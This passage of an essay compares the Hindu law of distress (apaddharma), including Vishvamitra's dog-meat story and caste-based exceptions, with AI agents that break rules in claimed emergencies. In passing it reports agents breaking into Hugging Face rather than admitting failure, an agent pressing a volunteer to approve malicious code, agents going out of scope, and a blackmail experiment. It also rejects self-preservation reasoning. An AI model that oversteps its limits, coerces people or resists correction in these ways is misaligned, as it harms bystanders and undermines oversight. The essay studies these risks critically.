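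Other work is more general. *ArGen* (2025) describes a method for turning principles inspired by dharma into machine-readable rules, and warns that any such translation is reductive. *Ethical and Philosophical Parallels of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Hindu Mythology* compares the dilemmas of the epic's characters with current questions about AI and responsibility. *Dealing With the Artificial General Intelligence Brahmastra*, a policy brief from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, compares a future self-improving AI with the Brahmastra, the most powerful weapon in the epics, and counts Ashvatthaman among the few warriors who had mastered it. He is a questionable example of mastery, since he launched such a weapon after the night raid and could not call it back.

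The comparisons below between people in distress and AI agents do not come from any of these works, and they hold only as far as the cases are alike.

### Telling need from desire

Bowles places apaddharma on a hazy line between desire and necessity, and the stories suggest that an onlooker cannot locate that line by asking the person concerned. Vishvamitra insists on his need but also praises the flavour of the meat. A person's conduct after the need is met is better evidence. Ushasti ate the beans but refused the water, whereas Narada's "arrow back" liked soldiering and kept at it after the distress had passed. This evidence comes too late to prevent a false claim, but it can expose one.

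Vishvamitra's main argument does not apply to AI systems. He says he must live in order to practise dharma, which is true of a man. But if an operator stops an AI agent halfway through a task, someone can restart it from the same files, while its other copies keep working. An agent that reasoned as Vishvamitra does would also have grounds for resisting every correction, because it can do no good while switched off. Even if AI systems turned out to have interests, an interruption would harm them far less than starvation harms a man.

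When a human life is at stake in an agent's task, the agent is judging someone else's need. The best reason for trusting a starving man is that he knows how hungry he is, and an agent has no such knowledge of the people it is trying to save. It is more like a passer-by who tells the Chandala that a stranger needs his meat.

In most of the recorded cases, the exception served to finish a task rather than to survive. Ashvatthaman needed a night attack only because he had sworn to kill the Pandavas. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face likewise needed to get around their instructions only because they did not report that the task was impossible.

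Experimenters can rerun an AI agent's situation with a permitted method that works, whereas nobody could repeat Vishvamitra's night with a bowl of rice in the hamlet. If agents break a rule about as often when a permitted method works as when none does, necessity does not explain the breach. There is a hint of this in AISI's tests, where some agents went out of scope although they had everything they needed. A proper test would change only whether the permitted method works. It would also leave something useful but unnecessary within reach, like Ushasti's water, and record whether the agent took that too.

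### Time to ask, and someone to ask

Those who would let the sufferer judge his own emergency and those who would send him to the learned may disagree less than it seems. Much depends on how fast he is dying and how far away the learned are. In Vishvamitra's case, famine had scattered the sages, but Ashvatthaman had Kripa beside him, advising him to consult his elders.

The law books also adjust their procedures when a matter is urgent. Govinda lets one learned Brahmin rule instead of ten when the need is pressing. Manu restricts who may testify in court, but Bowles points out that he relaxes this in a crisis (8.61). In both cases the writer accepts a less qualified person before doing without anyone else. Someone in distress could sensibly do the same, by asking whoever is nearest before relying only on himself.

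An AI agent can follow it much more easily than a starving man can. The agent can usually send a message within a second, and it does not grow weaker while it waits. If the user is asleep, it can try an engineer on duty or a contact the user named in advance. An agent guarding a hospital's network, though, might see an attack that will spread within minutes, while a person may take an hour to answer. Agents also work quickly enough to produce more questions than one person can read. But lack of time does not explain what happened at Hugging Face, where the agents wrote to one another at length and almost none considered writing to a human.

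Companies could check how often an AI agent is right when it claims that it cannot wait for a person's answer, by recording when the answer came and when the harm would have occurred. If the answer nearly always came first, agents would have little reason to act alone. If it often came too late, it might be better to authorise a few safe acts in advance, as Manu did for the man who had missed six meals. The Sanskrit texts contain no such record for famines, so nobody can say how many people would have died waiting for an assembly.

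### What the judge gains by the verdict

Everyone who gives an opinion in the dog-meat story has a stake in the answer. Vishvamitra wants to eat, and the Chandala wants to keep his food. The Brahmins who probably composed the story also gain, because in it a learned man overrules his critic and a god sends rain. A judge with a stake can still be right, as the Chandala was about Agastya, but other people need to check his reasons instead of relying on his character.

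*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) surveys moral traditions for people who govern data, and credits the Indian ones with the idea of the fiduciary, a person who must look after someone else's interests. The law of distress is not the best place to find one, because its writers were mostly Brahmins who decided what Brahmins could do and exempted learned Brahmins from the king's emergency taxes. Baudhayana's judge, who keeps only ten days' grain, comes closer, since a man who wants little has less reason to bend a ruling.

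An AI agent does not need to eat, but its training may have favoured whatever earned a high score. That can bias its conclusions in much the same direction as hunger would, whether or not the agent wants anything. Its developer is not entirely neutral either when it writes the rules for exceptions, because customers pay for finished work and are less attracted to an agent that often stops to ask.

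Asking another agent helps only if that agent differs in some relevant way. Two copies of one model have the same training and are likely to make the same mistake. Two Brahmins who studied under one teacher and are hungry in the same famine have a similar problem, but unlike the copies, they have separate memories and so might disagree.

The effect of gain is easy to test. An experimenter could give agents an impossible task and tell half of them that an accurate report of failure earns full marks. If those agents break the rules much less often than the rest, the prospect of a score was affecting the other agents' judgment. PropensityBench has already shown that pressure raises the rate of violations. This test would show whether removing the pressure lowers the rate, even when the task remains impossible.

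### Who bears the cost

Ushasti risked only his own purity when he ate the beans. Many of the other permissions put the loss on someone else, usually a person of lower rank. Vishvamitra's rule is to steal from a low person first. Apastamba says that a student must obtain his teacher's fee righteously, but in distress may take it from a Shudra or an Ugra, a man of low mixed birth. Bowles remarks that this preserves the teacher's livelihood and the student's obligation at the expense of the lower classes. Apastamba also forbids a teacher to exploit a student so much that his studies suffer, unless the teacher is in distress (1.8.24). Manu advises a king to give up his wealth to save his wife, and to give up both his wealth and his wife to save himself (7.213).

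The fable that Bhishma tells straight after his defence of Vishvamitra (12.141-145) is an exception. In Bowles's summary, a bird-hunter caught in a storm shelters under a dove's tree. He has the dove's wife in a cage, but she urges her husband to receive him as a guest. The hunter asks for food. The dove lives from day to day and has none, so he walks into the fire to become the meal. The hunter is so ashamed that he gives up his trade. Nobody could suspect the dove of inventing an emergency for his own benefit. Most people could not be expected to do what he did, but the fable shows that the compilers could imagine a crisis in which the one who decides what to do also bears the harm.

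#### The Shudra and the Chandala

Manu's section on distress gives a Shudra very little extra freedom. If he cannot find work serving the higher classes, he may live by handicrafts (10.99-100). Bowles notes, following the historian Ludo Rocher, that Manu means the crafts that serve those same classes. Much of the rest of the passage repeats the Shudra's ordinary duty of service. A Brahmin in distress may become a soldier, a farmer or a trader, while a Shudra may make things for the people he already worked for. Yajnavalkya is more generous and allows the Shudra to trade (1.120).

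The Chandala is outside even this, because Manu's section covers only the four classes. In the dog-meat story he is allowed to speak, but the composers slant the debate against him. Bowles finds that they describe his village in terms meant to stress how low and impure its people are. Vishvamitra tells him that he has no authority on dharma. Manu says the same of Shudras, though he does not exclude them from dharma altogether (10.126). Under the early law books, a Brahmin who had spoken with a Chandala had to purify himself by speaking with another Brahmin, because even conversation was a source of impurity.

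In Ganguli's version, the Chandala's last speech warns that a learned man who takes dog's meat from an unclean wretch will suffer the pangs of repentance. Ganguli adds "like me" in brackets after the insult, which makes the Chandala apply it to himself. The Chandala then falls silent and loses his food. The speech is a Brahmin composer's idea of what such a man would say, so readers cannot learn from it what a real dog owner in a famine would have said.

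In *Śunahśepa Unbound*, David White (1986) studies how these stories exclude outsiders. He starts from the myth of Shunahshepa, the son whom the starving Ajigarta set out to kill, and calls it the first Brahmin acknowledgement of peoples outside the four classes. He then describes a lasting contrast between a centre, where the Brahmin Vasishtha lives by his cows, and a chaotic edge, where the excluded live by their dogs. White puts Vishvamitra at the edge, as a non-Brahmin ascetic whose power breaks the rules. According to Bowles, Vishvamitra curses fifty of his sons in one version of the Shunahshepa story and so becomes the ancestor of many outsiders, whom the Mahabharata calls dog-cookers (13.3.8). Vishvamitra insists he can imitate the outsiders' conduct without becoming one of them, but in the wider body of myth some of them are his descendants.

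In *Myths of the Dog-Man*, a review of White's later book, Lorenzen explains White's broader view that people nearly everywhere have imagined distant barbarians as half-human monsters and used them to define what is civilised. If White is right, the Chandala's ignorance of dharma is partly there to make Vishvamitra's understanding look deeper.

White and Bowles differ over why the composers thought the Chandala could not understand an exception. White, whom Bowles quotes, suggests that the Chandala lives in a "perpetual catastrophic state" of apaddharma. A man in constant emergency has no ordinary rules to suspend or return to. Bowles's explanation is that the composers thought him incapable by nature. This fits Vishvamitra's retort better, since Vishvamitra denies the man's authority without asking how he lives. It is also the harsher view, because the Chandala would still be judged incapable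 even if his circumstances improved.

Pardon is also unequal in the epic. Bhishma warns the king not to think that the low-born have the same rights as the high-born. Bowles says this presumably means that a king should overlook a Brahmin's breach but not a low-born man's. Bhishma then quotes the god Indra's advice for times of crisis, which is to suppress the untrained and protect the learned (12.140.33). An equally starving Chandala who stole from Vishvamitra could therefore expect much less sympathy.

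#### The anti-caste objection

Varshney reports that some modern critics think this history should rule out Hindu moral philosophy as a guide. They point to the oppression of tribal peoples and of Dalits, the communities below the traditional caste hierarchy, and to patriarchal works such as Manu's. They also object to liberal Hindus who describe a "pristine tolerant Hinduism", and Varshney admits that his own account could be seen that way. In reply, he cites a writer named Siddhartha, who argues that people can now separate caste and gender from Hinduism and rediscover a plural and compassionate tradition. Varshney also mentions an argument that rigid caste was a colonial creation. That argument may hold for later history, but it cannot account for the rules on distress, which ranked people by class long before any European ruled India.

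Whether caste can be separated from apaddharma depends on the rule. Shankara's limit is easy to separate, because it lets any person in danger of death eat what he must and stop when the danger ends. The six-meal rule can also be separated, if the owner's religious failings no longer justify taking from him. Gautama's descending order of livelihoods cannot, because it depends on ranked classes. The trust in learned judges is the hardest part to separate. The idea that trained people judge better is reasonable, but the writers reserved most of the training for men of the higher classes and then treated other people's lack of it as a reason to ignore them.

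The objection is therefore strongest against anyone who adopts the texts' choice of judges as well as their questions. Danika and Wiranata propose dharma as a foundation for AI ethics, drawing on sources that include the *Manusmriti* and interviews with Hindu leaders and AI experts in Yogyakarta and Bali. They are concerned about biased algorithms and the lack of human accountability. Manu's rules on distress would be a poor remedy for bias, because under them the relief a person gets depends partly on his birth.

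#### The cost to strangers

An AI system is less justified than Vishvamitra in harming other people, because it risks hardly anything itself. He risked his purity and his next life. When the agents broke into Hugging Face, the losses fell on a company that had no part in the test. The companies' rules rank instructions from the developer and the user, but a stranger whose server is in the way gives none. During the task, the stranger has about as little say as the Chandala had, although birth does not fix anyone's place in this ranking as it does in caste, and the stranger in one task may be the user in the next.

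Varshney retells the epic's story of Ekalavya, a tribal youth who asks Drona to teach him archery. Drona refuses, so Ekalavya practises in front of a statue of him and becomes the best archer in the world. Drona then claims his right thumb as a teacher's fee, and Ekalavya cuts it off. Varshney uses the story to warn that an open model is of little use to communities that cannot afford to run it. The story also shows how much an outsider can be made to give up to a system that has excluded him.

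A stranger's refusal sometimes protects him. The volunteer whom AISI's agent pressed to approve malicious code refused, and the code stayed out of the project, but Vishvamitra took the meat although its owner refused. Incident reports could show how often refusal protects people if they recorded who lost something, whether that person had a chance to refuse, and whether the refusal held. The equivalent evidence for ancient India would be a Shudra's or a Chandala's own account of how the rules worked, but the texts that Bowles discusses were written by Brahmins.

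### Whether a later reckoning restrains anyone

The prospect of penance may make a man think harder before he breaks a rule, but there is little evidence that it did. The law books list penances in detail but do not record how many people performed them, and the example of Ashvatthaman shows that a man in a rage may accept any punishment in advance.

An AI system does no penance. Its developer can retrain, restrict or withdraw it, but none of these makes it suffer anything comparable to a month of hunger. Retraining is more like changing a man's character than making him atone. It may not even affect the copy that broke the rule, since that copy usually stops running when its task ends. The developer pays for the pause in its work and for any damages, so having to answer for a violation is more likely to restrain the developer than the model.

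A reckoning does have one advantage with AI systems, which is better evidence. Nobody could reconstruct what Vishvamitra had eaten that week, but a company can keep an agent's full log and replay the situation with a new version, as OpenAI did. That helps with repair even if it deters nothing.

An experiment could test whether review also deters agents from making exceptions. Developers could tell some agents that a person will review every exception, tell others nothing, and compare how often each group makes one. The apparent stakes would have to be the same in both groups. Claude behaved better in Anthropic's blackmail experiment when it wrote that the scenario was a test, but that may have been because it thought nothing was at stake. If the warning made no difference, all the protection would have to come from limits that apply before or during the act.

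### How many declared emergencies would be false

If real emergencies are rare enough, even an agent with good judgment will usually be wrong when it declares one. As an invented example, suppose that 1 task in 10,000 is a real emergency, and that the agent recognises 99% of these but also raises a false alarm in 1% of all other tasks.

In a million tasks there would be 100 real emergencies, and the system would declare 99 of them. It would also raise a false alarm in 1% of the other 999,900 tasks, which is 9,999. The chance that a declared emergency is real is therefore

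99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098, or slightly under 1%.

About 99 of every 100 emergencies the system declared would be false. It judges 99% of individual tasks correctly, but there are so many ordinary tasks that its mistakes about them far outnumber the real emergencies.

The same judge would do far better in a famine. If half the people who came to him were starving, 99 of every 100 claims he accepted would be true. This may be the best defence of Bhishma's advice for a twelve-year drought, but it is also a reason not to extend that advice to an office assistant that meets a real emergency once in 10,000 tasks. The number of copies also matters, because a sage with poor judgment steals one haunch, while a model with a 1% error rate makes those errors wherever it runs.

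A countable trigger would remove many false alarms. Suppose that the system may act only if some definite sign is also present, such as an alarm from a particular sensor, and that the sign appears in 90% of real emergencies and 1% of false alarms. A second judge who approves 95% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones would help as well:

| Arrangement, per million tasks | Real emergencies acted on | False alarms acted on | Share false |
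|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 99 | 9,999 | 99% |
| With a countable trigger | 89 | 100 | 53% |
| With a second judge | 94 | 500 | 84% |
| With both | 85 | 5 | 6% |

The combination works very well, but it misses 15 of the 100 real emergencies, while the system alone misses one. Those 15 are like the case of the sick child who is in danger before the sixth missed meal.

The figures also assume that the checks fail independently of the system and of each other. If the sign tended to appear in the tasks that confuse the system, say in 20% of its false alarms, about 2,000 false alarms would get through and 96% of the resulting acts would be mistaken. A second judge that is a copy of the first might approve nearly everything. A human judge would have to read about 10,000 requests to find 99 good ones, and might stop reading them properly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes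 a loan officer who has approved a model's recommendation three hundred times a day for a year, and says this person has not been overseeing the model. Applying the trigger first would be better, because only about 190 requests would then reach the judge.

Limiting what may be done in an emergency reduces the harm from each false alarm, but not the number of false alarms. Suppose that an unlimited act does 100 units of harm when the alarm is false and 1,000 units of good when it is real. The system alone would then do about 1,000,000 units of harm and 99,000 of good. If a limit cut the harm of each mistake to 1 unit and halved the good, the totals would be about 10,000 units of harm and 49,500 of good, so the system, though no more reliable, would do more good than harm. Manu's ban on storing food for the next day, as Buhler reads it, works this way, and so does Anthropic's permission to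 give out an emergency number.

Disclosure does not prevent the first mistake either, but it lets people undo some of the damage. If the system reported every exception at once and its users could reverse 80% of the mistaken acts, about 2,000 of the 9,999 would do lasting harm. Users could not reverse a publication that other people had already read, for example. The developer could also learn from the reports how often the system was wrong. If the developer used them to cut the false-alarm rate by 90%, the system would still raise about ten false alarms for every real emergency it found. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000, the rate of real emergencies, before half of the system's declarations were true.
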